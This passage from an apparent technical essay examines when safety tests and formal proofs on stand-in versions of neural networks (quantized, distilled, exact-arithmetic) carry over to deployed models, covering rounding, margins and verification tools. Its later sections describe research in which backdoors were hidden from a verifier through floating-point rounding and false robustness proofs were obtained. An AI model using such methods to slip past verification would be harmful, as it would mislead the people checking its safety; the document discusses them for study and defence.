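# At What Level of Abstraction Must an AI Model Be Simulated for Safety Claims to Hold?

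## What can stand in for a deployed model when its safety is tested?

An AI model such as a chatbot is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Developers and outside researchers test such models for safety by checking, for instance, whether a model refuses to help someone build a weapon. The version they test often differs from the one the public uses. The deployed system is the model as it runs for users, including its weights, number format, software, hardware and serving settings. A stand-in is any version or description of the model that someone studies for evidence in place of the deployed system, and the gap is any difference in behaviour or inner working between the two.

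Suppose a laboratory tests a language model on 1,000 harmful requests, storing each weight in 16 bits and submitting one request at a time, and the model refuses every one. The company then serves the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, on machines that process many users' requests together in large batches. A 16-bit code can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit code only 16, so almost every weight in the served model differs slightly from the one tested. Batching can also change the order in which the machine adds numbers, which slightly alters the results. The test therefore showed 1,000 refusals by a computation that no user will run. The served model may well refuse too, since both versions come from the same training, but the 1,000 refusals do not establish this without some reason to think the differences are harmless.

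### From a function to a chip

The same model can be described as a function on real numbers, a set of stored weights, a program, a serving stack, or a physical chip. Each of these levels specifies more of the computation than the one before it.

The most abstract description of a model is a mathematical function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it as f(x; θ), where x is the input, a list of real numbers, and θ stands for the weights. The output is a list of scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's decision is the answer with the highest score. In a language model, the possible answers are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the scores are called logits. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The function's arithmetic is exact, so its output doesn't depend on the machine, but no computer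 runs it because real numbers can have unlimited digits.

A computer has to hold each number in a fixed number of bits, so the next level of description down is a file of weights stored in some number format. Most formats are floating point, a binary version of scientific notation that stores a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that places the point. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this in decimal, with three significant digits. Both 3450 and 0.486 fit exactly, as 3.45 × 10³ and 4.86 × 10⁻¹. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 1250. This rounding can happen after every operation.

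People usually use "the model" to mean the file of weights, but a model's name does not specify even the number format of those weights. OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to many competing hosts, labels the number format of each host's version. Its documentation page *PublicEndpointQuantization* lists eight formats, from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, and a ninth label, "unknown".

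Below the weights comes the program, which settles the order of the operations. In exact arithmetic the order of a sum makes no difference. With rounding it does, and a sum of three numbers is enough to see it. Double precision, the standard 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits. Up to 2⁵³ it can represent every whole number, but just above that only the even ones. Now compute

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³.

The exact value of the bracket, 2⁵³ + 1, is odd and has no representation. It lies halfway between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the usual rule (round to nearest, and in a tie take the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0) gives 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. Take the same three numbers in another order,

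(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1,

and the answer is 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative: moving the brackets can change the result. The format matters as well as the order. Szász and colleagues point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, worked from left to right, gives 0 in 32-bit single precision and 1 in double.

These examples are deliberately extreme, but ordinary lists show the same effect on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines took four positive numbers and their negatives, which sum to exactly zero, and added them in 10,000 random orders. The program returned 102 different answers, all very close to zero.

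A neural network adds up very long lists of numbers, and fast software may vary the order in which it adds them, called the reduction order. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. To keep the cores busy, a program may split a long sum into pieces, add each piece on a different core and then combine the partial sums. The best split depends on the size of the job, so the same weights can pass through different reduction orders. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists other choices made in turning a network's description into a running program. Software may fuse two layers into one or choose among several algorithms for the same operation according to the workload, and mathematical libraries do not all round functions such as the exponential in the same way. ONNX, the file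 format researchers commonly use to give a network to a verification tool, does not record the order of operations at all, so two programs can both implement an ONNX file correctly and still disagree in the last digits.

The serving stack consists of the inference engine, numerical libraries, hardware and batching rules that turn weights into answers for many customers at once. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) describe what the engine varies from moment to moment. The engine groups a request with whatever others are waiting, and it may process a long prompt in chunks of different sizes. It caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, but may discard and recompute them when memory is short. Operators make these choices for speed, and in exact arithmetic they would not affect the answer. In floating point they can, because they change the shapes of the computations and therefore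 the order in which terms are summed. Two identical requests can thus go through different arithmetic because one arrived when the system was busier.

For a customer, the deployed system includes even more. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) treats a hosted model as a "service object" defined by features that include the model variant, the provider, the interface, the amount of text it accepts and the time of measurement. The time matters because a host can change its set-up without changing the model's name.

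The lowest level is the chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) separates differences caused by software, where programs order the operations differently, from those caused by hardware design. The hardware differences arise mostly in the matrix units of modern GPUs, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Individual floating-point operations follow a published standard, but these units add many products together using their own internal widths and rounding points. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Nvidia's units cut digits off where the standard would round them, and the details change between chip generations. Format names can also be misleading, since a multiplication labelled 32-bit on recent Nvidia GPUs typically runs in a mode that first rounds its inputs to a 10-bit significand, unless the programmer switches that mode off.

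*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, which are easily confused. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment. It is reproducible, in the strict sense, if it returns the same result bit for bit on different hardware, such as two models of GPU. Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode" that provides only determinism.

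Szász and colleagues distinguish the function f(x; θ) from the deployed network r(x; θ, E), where E is the whole environment: number format, hardware, software optimisations and order of operations. If the environment varies unpredictably, r returns the set of all lists of scores that have some chance of appearing for a given input. A claim about the deployed system must then hold for every list in that set, but a test run produces only one.

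### Copies, students and reconstructions

The stand-ins described so far change only how the network is executed. Others replace all or part of the network.

The mildest change is quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) describes the 4-bit formats that recent GPUs support. Each weight must be stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Real weights do not fall in that range, so each block of neighbouring weights shares a scale, a number that the machine multiplies the stored values by to return them to the right size. For example, if the largest weight in a block of four is 0.90 and is stored as 6, the scale is 0.90 ÷ 6 = 0.15.

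| Original weight | Divided by 0.15 | Nearest grid value | Weight after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.90 |
| −0.31 | −2.07 | −2 | −0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The largest weight is stored exactly and the smallest is rounded to zero. If the first weight were 3.60, the scale would be 0.60, and the weight of 0.08 would also be rounded to zero. According to Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, the central difficulty at 4 bits is that one outlier stretches the scale and forces every ordinary value in its block onto a coarse grid. In practice, MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 weights and NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. Both store the scale in 8 bits, which brings the total to 4.25 and 4.5 bits per weight, respectively. Some systems quantize only the weights, while others also quantize the activations, the intermediate numbers the network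 computes as it runs.

Quantization error is the same on every run, which matters for testing because the rounding error in a long sum varies from run to run when the order of the reduction changes. Changing the order leaves the weights alone, whereas quantization alters them, so the quantized copy would be a slightly different function even in exact arithmetic.

Which version of a model counts as the copy depends on how the developer trained it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained its open models with 4-bit weights during the last phase of training, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar procedure for most of that model's weights. For such models, a higher-precision version would be a stand-in for the 4-bit original.

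Distillation goes further and trains a new network. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is often larger. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, whereas the teacher supplies a probability for every token, for example 70 per cent for one word, 25 per cent for a near-synonym and 5 per cent for everything else. In the classical method, the student's probabilities π are trained to match the teacher's probabilities q by minimising −Σ q(a) log π(a), summed over all tokens a, at each position in the text. A looser method trains the student on text the teacher has written, without access to the probabilities. In both methods the student has its own weights and shares with the teacher only a pattern of outputs on the training material, as far as it has the capacity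 to learn that pattern.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations at a chosen layer and leaves the original network in place. The activations form a list of numbers, h, which may not be individually meaningful to a human reader. The SAE's encoder turns h into a much longer list, z, which is almost all zeros and whose few non-zero entries are called active features. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the activations, ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction belonging to one feature and b is a constant offset. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimize the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty for using many features. One common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of features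 for each input. The part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. If a researcher feeds ĥ to the later layers in place of h, the computation omits that error, so the model being run is a stand-in for the original.

### Why people test something else

Developers and researchers both run models at reduced precision, largely to save money. As Jokar explains, the hardware must read the model's weights from memory for each new token, so using fewer bits per weight makes answers faster and cheaper. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights, which would fill about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each. In its 4-bit format, it fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Researchers have the same memory constraints and smaller budgets. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 (671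 billion weights) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) because they fitted in the available GPU memory. A stand-in may therefore run at either lower or higher precision than the deployed system.

Lack of access is a separate obstacle, because companies keep the weights of many leading models private and outsiders can only send requests and read replies. Even when weights are open, many people still use a host. *Not Pinning Your OpenRouter Provider Might Invalidate Your …* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, describes safety researchers who test open models through OpenRouter because running them on their own hardware is expensive and cumbersome. Unless they fix the provider, successive requests may go to hosts that use different number formats. A commenter disputed the expense, estimating that for large batches of prompts a rented GPU costs about as much per token as a hosted service. The author replied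 that the machines would sit idle between experiments while a researcher is still revising prompts, and much of this work does seem to proceed that way.

Formal verification also needs a stand-in, because the running program is hard to verify. Researchers try to prove statements such as "for every input within distance ε of this one, the network's decision stays the same". They mostly prove these about the network as a function on real numbers. That function is fixed and has simple rules, and verifiers can calculate bounds on its outputs layer by layer. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that to prove the same thing about the running program, one would want the low-level code of every library involved, and existing software verification tools struggle with the size and complexity of neural-network code.

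SAEs help researchers understand the model, which the other stand-ins do little to make easier. A quantized copy is about as opaque as the original, and a student model, though smaller, may be no easier to understand. With an SAE, a researcher can see which features were active when a model produced a given answer, try to work out what each one means, and change one to see what happens. For any given token, the SAE replaces a dense list of activations with a small set of active features, drawn from a very large pool, that a person can read through. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first version 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

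## When does a finding about a stand-in carry over to the real system?

Safety tests mostly record decisions, such as which token a model chose or whether it refused a request. A decision depends only on which score is highest, so the scores can change a little without changing the decision. How much they can change depends on the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next one.

### Comparing the margin with the gap

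Let f stand for the stand-in's scores on some input and r for the deployed system's. Suppose the stand-in chooses answer a, with margin m. For any rival answer b,

r_a − r_b = (f_a − f_b) + [(r_a − f_a) − (r_b − f_b)].

The term f_a − f_b is at least m. The term in square brackets is how much the gap between the two systems changes a's lead over b. Let D be the maximum size of this change across all rivals. Then a's lead in the deployed system is at least m − D. If m is greater than D, a still beats every rival, so the deployed system makes the same decision as the stand-in.

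If the stand-in's margin is 0.30 and the margin can change by at most 0.05, the deployed margin is at least 0.25 and the decision carries over. If the margin can change by up to 0.40, the deployed margin could be as low as −0.10, and a rival would win. The decision may still be the same, since the actual change may be smaller or in a's favour, but the stand-in result is no longer enough to establish that. If a researcher knows only that no individual score moves by more than ε, then D, the limit on the margin's change, is 2ε, because a's score could fall by ε while the rival's rises by ε.

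Two networks can give nearly equal scores on every input and still make different decisions. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) distinguishes ε-equivalence, where two networks' outputs never differ by more than ε, from Top-1 equivalence, where both networks always rank the same answer first. It reports networks that are ε-equivalent but not Top-1 equivalent on the same inputs.

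They also show how to calculate a minimum margin from a model's confidence. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities so that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the winner's probability is at least δ, every rival's is at most 1 − δ, so the margin is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). A confidence of 90 per cent guarantees a margin of at least about 2.20, and 99 per cent guarantees at least about 4.60. If D were 2, every decision the stand-in makes with 90 per cent confidence would carry over, but one made with 60 per cent confidence might not.

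A stand-in often differs from the deployed system in several ways at once. By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most the sum of the separate changes. Suppose quantization can change a margin by up to 0.20, a different GPU by 0.03 and batching by 0.02. The total is at most 0.25, so a finding with a margin of 0.30 still holds. If the researcher also replaced some activations with a reconstruction that can change the margin by 0.10, the total could reach 0.35, and the finding would no longer be guaranteed to hold. The changes may partly cancel in practice, but a guarantee has to cover the case where they don't.

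The same addition works inside a network. *T3C* (2026), a paper on compressing networks, bounds the change in the scores by a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the product of the size of the change in that layer's weights, the size of the activations entering the layer, and the factor by which later layers can amplify a disturbance. The amplification factors are numerical estimates, and the bound covers only a chosen set of calibration inputs.

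### What different claims require

A claim that a system never does something needs a bound on the gap between the stand-in and the real system at every input the claim covers. One example is the claim that a collision-avoidance network never advises a pilot to turn towards a nearby aircraft. A single exception refutes such a claim, and testing cannot rule out exceptions among untested inputs. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) consider this standard too strict for many uses. They point out that two compressed networks might both fail it even though one strays from the original on 0.5 per cent of inputs and the other on 10 per cent. They propose requiring the compressed network's outputs to stay within ε of the original's on at least a chosen share of inputs. Their definition measures that share by volume, so regions of equal size count equally, even though real inputs cluster in some regions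 and rarely fall in others.

Claims about rates are easier to transfer. The failure rates of two versions can differ by at most the share of users' requests on which they decide differently. To transfer a rate claim, it is therefore enough to estimate that share for the requests the system will receive and allow for sampling error. The laboratory's model refused all 1,000 harmful requests, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent would do the same about one time in twenty. If the served model decides differently from the tested one on 0.1 per cent of requests, its failure rate could be 0.4 per cent.

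Comparing two overall scores is a poor way to estimate p, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected published results for 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on some task. The share of items that one model got right and the other got wrong was typically about five times the difference in overall accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, yet in 128 of those the models got different items right. If a model refuses everything, changes can't cancel out, because it has no failures to correct and every changed decision is a new failure.

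Singh also calculates how many test items it takes to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a tolerance t. The number is about 6.18 × p/t², where p is the rate at which the models disagree. This allows a 5 per cent risk of wrongly declaring the accuracies equivalent and gives an 80 per cent chance of correctly declaring them equivalent. At the median disagreement in Singh's collection, 12 per cent, a tolerance of two percentage points requires 1,855 items, and a tolerance of one point requires four times as many. These are minimums because the formula assumes that the true difference is zero. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a tolerance in advance.

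If two versions differ on one request in 10,000, the average failure rate barely changes, but an attacker who can query the deployed system may find that request and reuse it. Attackers look for inputs where the margin is small, so a claim of resistance to attack requires a margin larger than D at the worst input they can reach.

Sampling can support such a claim in one special setting. In randomized smoothing, an operator adds random noise to an input many times and lets the network vote on the noisy copies. If the winning answer takes a large enough share of the votes, p_A, no alteration of the input below a certain size can change the result, whoever chooses the alteration. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, carry this guarantee over to a quantized or pruned copy (pruning removes some of a network's weights or neurons). Let ζ be an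 upper limit on the share of noisy inputs on which the two networks disagree, and p_B the runner-up's share of the votes. The guarantee survives, with a smaller protected radius, if

p_A − ζ ≥ p_B + ζ.

This is the margin rule with votes in place of scores. For an 8-bit copy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, ζ averaged 0.006. If the winning class has 80 per cent of the votes, a ζ of that size reduces the protected radius only from 0.84 to 0.82 times the noise level. But the guarantee applies to the vote, so the operator has to deploy the vote and run the model many times for each answer.

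For a claim about internal mechanism to carry over, such as that a model refuses because it recognises a request as harmful, the stand-in must match more than the real system's outputs. One program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and another can compute n(n + 1)/2. Their outputs always agree, but a finding about the loop does not carry over to the second program, which has no loop. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study of what it would take to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces its internal causes and effects. Its strict definition of emulation requires both systems to follow the same rule from each state to the next, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Researchers can test for a looser match of this kind in neural networks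 using causal abstraction, a theory of when one system's internal steps correspond to another's.

### How small gaps grow in generated text

A chatbot chooses each token based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced. As long as two versions choose the same tokens, they share the same input and the margin rule applies at each step. Once they choose different tokens, their inputs differ, so a bound on the gap for a shared input no longer limits how far apart the two answers can drift.

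Suppose each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of flipping, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flip is then about 10 per cent over 100 decisions, about 63 per cent over 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and more than 99 per cent over 5,000.

The average chance of a flip per token is not enough to predict how many answers will change, because token choices are not independent and flips are more likely where two words are almost equally probable. Suppose there is an average of one flip per 1,000 tokens, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. If the flips were concentrated in as few answers as possible, only 0.1 per cent of answers would contain any. If they were spread evenly, every answer would contain exactly one.

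Many services choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so even two runs of the same system can produce different texts. It is therefore more useful to compare how likely the stand-in and the deployed system are to produce an outcome, such as harmful instructions. If the two never differ by more than 0.001 in the probability of any set of next tokens, whatever the text so far, then the probability of any outcome after 1,000 tokens differs by at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percentage points. This bound doesn't assume that tokens are independent, but it is too loose to be much use. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the per-token difference would have to be no more than about 0.00001.

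The effect on safety may be far smaller, since many flips only change the wording. A model that begins its refusal with "Sorry" instead of "I can't" has still refused. For claims about rates, comparing how often the two versions refuse in their full answers is therefore a better test than counting changed tokens.

### Measuring the gap or proving a bound on it

To measure a gap, researchers run both versions on the same inputs and count the flips. Small gaps take fewer samples to measure. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a share to within half a percentage point at 99 per cent confidence takes 216,900 samples if the true share is one half, but 41,500 if it is 5 per cent. The result applies only to inputs like those in the sample. On other inputs, D could be larger than the largest change observed, so a claim that something never happens needs a proof.

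The obvious proof bounds each network separately and subtracts, which works badly. Suppose a neuron computes 1.00x in the original and 0.98x in the copy, where x lies between 0 and 10. Taken separately, the outputs range from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 9.8, so the difference could apparently be anything from −9.8 to 10. But both neurons receive the same x, and the true difference is 0.02x, which is never more than 0.2. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced differential verification, which follows the difference itself through both networks. At a layer with weights W in one network and W′ in the other, and incoming activations h and h′,

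Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′.

The term W(h − h′) passes on the difference from earlier layers, and (W − W′)h′ adds the effect of the change in this layer's weights. If the copy is close to the original, both terms stay small.

The bounds become loose at the ReLU, a common non-linear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the incoming value could be positive or negative, the verifier encloses the function in a simpler shape that includes some impossible values. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give the example of (x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs are between 0 and 1. The true output lies between 0 and 2, but the standard analysis gives a range from 0 to 3. A real network has hundreds or thousands of ReLUs, and the excess accumulates.

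Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, show how quickly guaranteed bounds on quantization error can loosen as the range of inputs grows. They tested networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a standard test for verification tools. When each input could vary by 0.012 in either direction, the tighter of their two methods confined the error in an output to an interval 1.4 wide on average. When each input could vary by 0.102, the interval was 706 wide, and an older method that tracks the difference between the original and quantized networks gave 435. At an intermediate variation of 0.074, their intervals were almost the same width for 6, 8 and 10 bits, although 10-bit quantization is much finer, so most of that width must come from slack in the analysis. Their methods analyze the original and quantized networks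 separately, which probably contributes, since the older method's intervals did shrink as the number of bits rose.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, tracks the difference between two networks. On one set of pruned digit-recognition networks, it proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for a leading general-purpose verifier. Tracking the difference did not help with Top-1 equivalence, because it leaves near-ties unresolved, but it did help when they required agreement only where the original network is confident. They also proved that checking Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm for such problems explodes as the problem grows. The equivalence proofs concern exact arithmetic, and Teuber and colleagues note that there is no principled argument that the available equivalence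 tools stay correct under floating-point rounding.

Another way to save work is to reuse an existing proof. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (2022), Ugare, Singh and Misailovic reuse parts of the original network's proof to verify its quantized or pruned copies. This made an existing verifier up to 4.1 times faster.

| Work | What the method establishes | Largest network tested |
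|---|---|---|
| Debbas and colleagues | Bound on quantization error for every input in a region | 6 layers of 50 neurons |
| Athavale and colleagues | One network gives the same confident answer to similar inputs | 500 neurons wide, or 6 layers of 50 |
| Teuber and colleagues | Original and pruned networks agree on every input in a region | 3 layers of 1,024 neurons |
| Li and colleagues | Original and pruned networks agree on 99.99% of a region | 5 layers of 2,048 neurons |
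| Ugare and colleagues | Smoothing guarantee carries over, with high statistical confidence | ResNet-50 |

ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and the larger gpt-oss model has several thousand times as many, so for language models researchers have to measure the gap, D, between the stand-in and the deployed system. That measurement can support a claim about how often a behavior occurs. A claim that it never occurs has no comparable support unless the stand-in is bit-exact (identical to the deployed system in every bit), which makes D zero.

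### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom asked a similar question about brains, namely whether an emulation could model only neurons and their connections or would need to include every molecule. They argue that the answer depends on scale separation, which means that the behaviour of interest is not sensitive to details below the level being modelled. Computers have this property, so one can emulate a computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents. Predicting the large-scale flow of a turbulent fluid, which lacks scale separation, requires simulating the small scales too.

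Computers have scale separation because engineers build in margins. They keep the voltages that represent 0 and 1 well apart, and each logic gate produces a clean 0 or 1 even when its input is slightly off. Small electrical disturbances therefore disappear instead of adding up.

Neural networks have no such protection between layers, which pass on small differences and sometimes amplify them. Selecting a token turns the scores into a single choice, but nothing keeps the top two scores apart. In an image classifier, narrow margins between the top two scores are unavoidable. If someone gradually changes a picture that the network labels "cat" into one that it labels "dog", the label has to change at some point, where the margin is zero. Close to that point, even a difference in rounding can change the label. Prompts consist of separate tokens and cannot change gradually, so exact ties are not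 inevitable in a language model, but near-ties can still occur.

A neural network is therefore guaranteed to have scale separation only at inputs where the margin exceeds D. The same stand-in may be detailed enough for a request that the model refuses by a wide margin but too coarse for a borderline one. Whether it is detailed enough also depends on the behaviour being studied, since rounding might change the wording of a refusal but not whether the model refuses.

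Brains are probably chaotic, so even an excellent emulation would eventually diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which accepts an emulation if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, because the original might have behaved in practically the same way. This standard is reasonable for a language model whose arithmetic already varies from run to run, but only for claims about how often a behaviour occurs, and only if the errors do not consistently favour one outcome. Quantization error is the same on every run, so even if it were smaller than the noise, it could push many borderline requests towards compliance, and averaging over more runs would not remove the effect.

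## Does a proof in exact arithmetic hold for a network that rounds?

A network in exact arithmetic has the same weights and layers as the deployed network and differs only in that it does not round. Most tests would not detect this difference, but it matters for formal verification because a proof covers every input in some region, including inputs where the margin is nearly zero and a tiny disturbance can change the decision.

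### What a verifier proves

The property researchers most often try to prove is robustness, meaning that the network's decision at an input x stays the same at every input x′ within a distance ε, the radius. For an image classifier, the distance ‖x′ − x‖ may be the Euclidean distance over all pixel values or the largest change to any single pixel. If a network is robust at x, no picture within the radius is an adversarial example, one that looks unchanged to a person but that the network labels differently.

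A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it can settle every case with a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers trade completeness for speed and sometimes return "unknown". Unsoundness is the more serious fault. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a scoring system that awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

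A verifier's soundness is relative to some description of the network. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its guarantees are correct for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they are correct for every output that the deployed network can produce. Most verifiers aim only for theoretical soundness. In exact arithmetic, a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so verifiers can pass the linear pieces to well-developed optimisation software. Rounding breaks this structure. It can also make a function fall where it shouldn't. SoftSign, which some networks apply between layers, computes x/(1 + |x|), and in exact arithmetic this never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two inputs for which the 32-bit version falls: 15 gives 0.9375, but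 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994.

One could verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues ran eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code for which they already knew the right verdict. The largest was a network with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11 per cent, the wrong verdict on 3 per cent, and no verdict on the rest.

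Rounding also causes problems for the competition's organisers. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records cases where the same input gave different outputs on different hardware, so the violation could disappear when the organisers reran it. They therefore published a second set of results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In 2026 they ran every submitted input on one fixed version of the software. An input that violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ now earns points for the tool that submitted it, but no longer counts against a rival tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the verdict on a borderline input depends on the implementation.

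### The first false guarantees

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can deliberately search for such borderline cases. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, found the image within the radius that the network classified correctly by the smallest margin, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding error changed the classification. Across 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of the networks' main operation, they refuted the proof in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82, while matrix multiplication on a GPU accounted for 8.

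This attack failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier, because its bounds are loose. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, whose margins were too small. Jia and Rinard could still obtain a false proof from CROWN by designing the network themselves. They also warn against the obvious fix of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Nothing guarantees that so small an allowance covers the effect of rounding, especially when an attacker can choose the weights.

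An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) added a backdoor to a digit classifier, so that a slight change to any image switched its label. Rounding in the optimisation software used by the verifier, MIPVerify, hid the backdoor. MIPVerify reported that 4.38 per cent of test images were open to attack, the same as for the clean network, when the true figure was 100 per cent.

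Zombori and colleagues also found a defence: adding random noise of about one part in a billion to the weights before verifying. This leaves an ordinary network's accuracy unchanged but disrupts the precise cancellation the backdoor depended on. The noise disabled the backdoor in about half of cases. In a network where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify then detected it for 98.3 per cent of test images. They expect that other numerical attacks are possible, and conclude that a reliable verifier has to account for every detail of the running computation.

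### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant

CROWN avoided this failure, which suggests that a loose enough method might be safe on ordinary networks without treating rounding specially. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines this possibility for a particularly simple kind of certificate.

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. Let m(x) be the winning class's margin over some rival at input x. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for this margin if, for any two inputs,

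|m(x₁) − m(x₂)| ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Moving from x to a point within distance ε can therefore lower the margin by at most L·ε. If

m(x) > L·ε

for every rival class, no rival can win anywhere within the radius, and the network is robust at x. This resembles the margin rule for stand-ins, with a change of input in place of a change of system.

The certifier calculates L from the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It does this once per network, then checks each input in milliseconds. But L covers the worst case over all inputs, so the margin usually falls by much less than L·ε, and the certifier rejects many robust inputs.

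Tobler, Syeda and Murray had already built and formally verified a certifier of this kind in 2025. It works in exact fractions, so its own calculation has no rounding error. But the network it certifies still rounds when it runs, which can make a certificate false. Suppose L is 1 and ε is 0.3, so the margin must exceed 0.300. Suppose also that the network computes a margin of 0.310, which passes by 0.010, and that rounding can shift the margin by up to 0.006 at any input.

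| Stage | Margin |
|---|---|
| Reported at x by the running network | 0.310 |
| Exact margin at x, if rounding had raised it by 0.006 | 0.304 |
| Exact margin at x′, after the largest fall that L allows | 0.004 |
| Margin at x′ in the running network, if rounding lowers it by 0.006 | −0.002 |

The rival wins at x′, although x passed the check. Each rounding error was smaller than the slack of 0.010, but together they exceeded it.

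A larger L doesn't solve the problem, because rounding makes values jump, and a network that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. If a function rounds to the nearest whole number, 0.499 becomes 0 and 0.501 becomes 1, a change of 1 over a distance of 0.002. Inputs closer to 0.5 on either side give the same jump over a shorter distance, so no fixed L is large enough. Jia and Rinard saw the same effect in a real network. When they changed one pixel by less than a millionth, the network's scores fluctuated irregularly, though no ReLU had switched on or off.

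Strictly speaking, some constant L does exist, because inputs in a finite number format cannot be arbitrarily close together, but it would be too large to be useful. If two inputs 10⁻⁸ apart had margins that differed by 10⁻⁶, L would have to be at least 100, and at a radius of 0.3 the check would require a margin above 30.

### Whether looseness absorbs the rounding

Murray tested the 2025 certifier on its three original networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, all running in 32-bit floating point. In one test, Murray searched for false certificates at any radius. The search started from a test image, moved to an image with a different label, and then narrowed in on the boundary between the two. It turned up false certificates for all three networks and stopped after finding 30 for each network.

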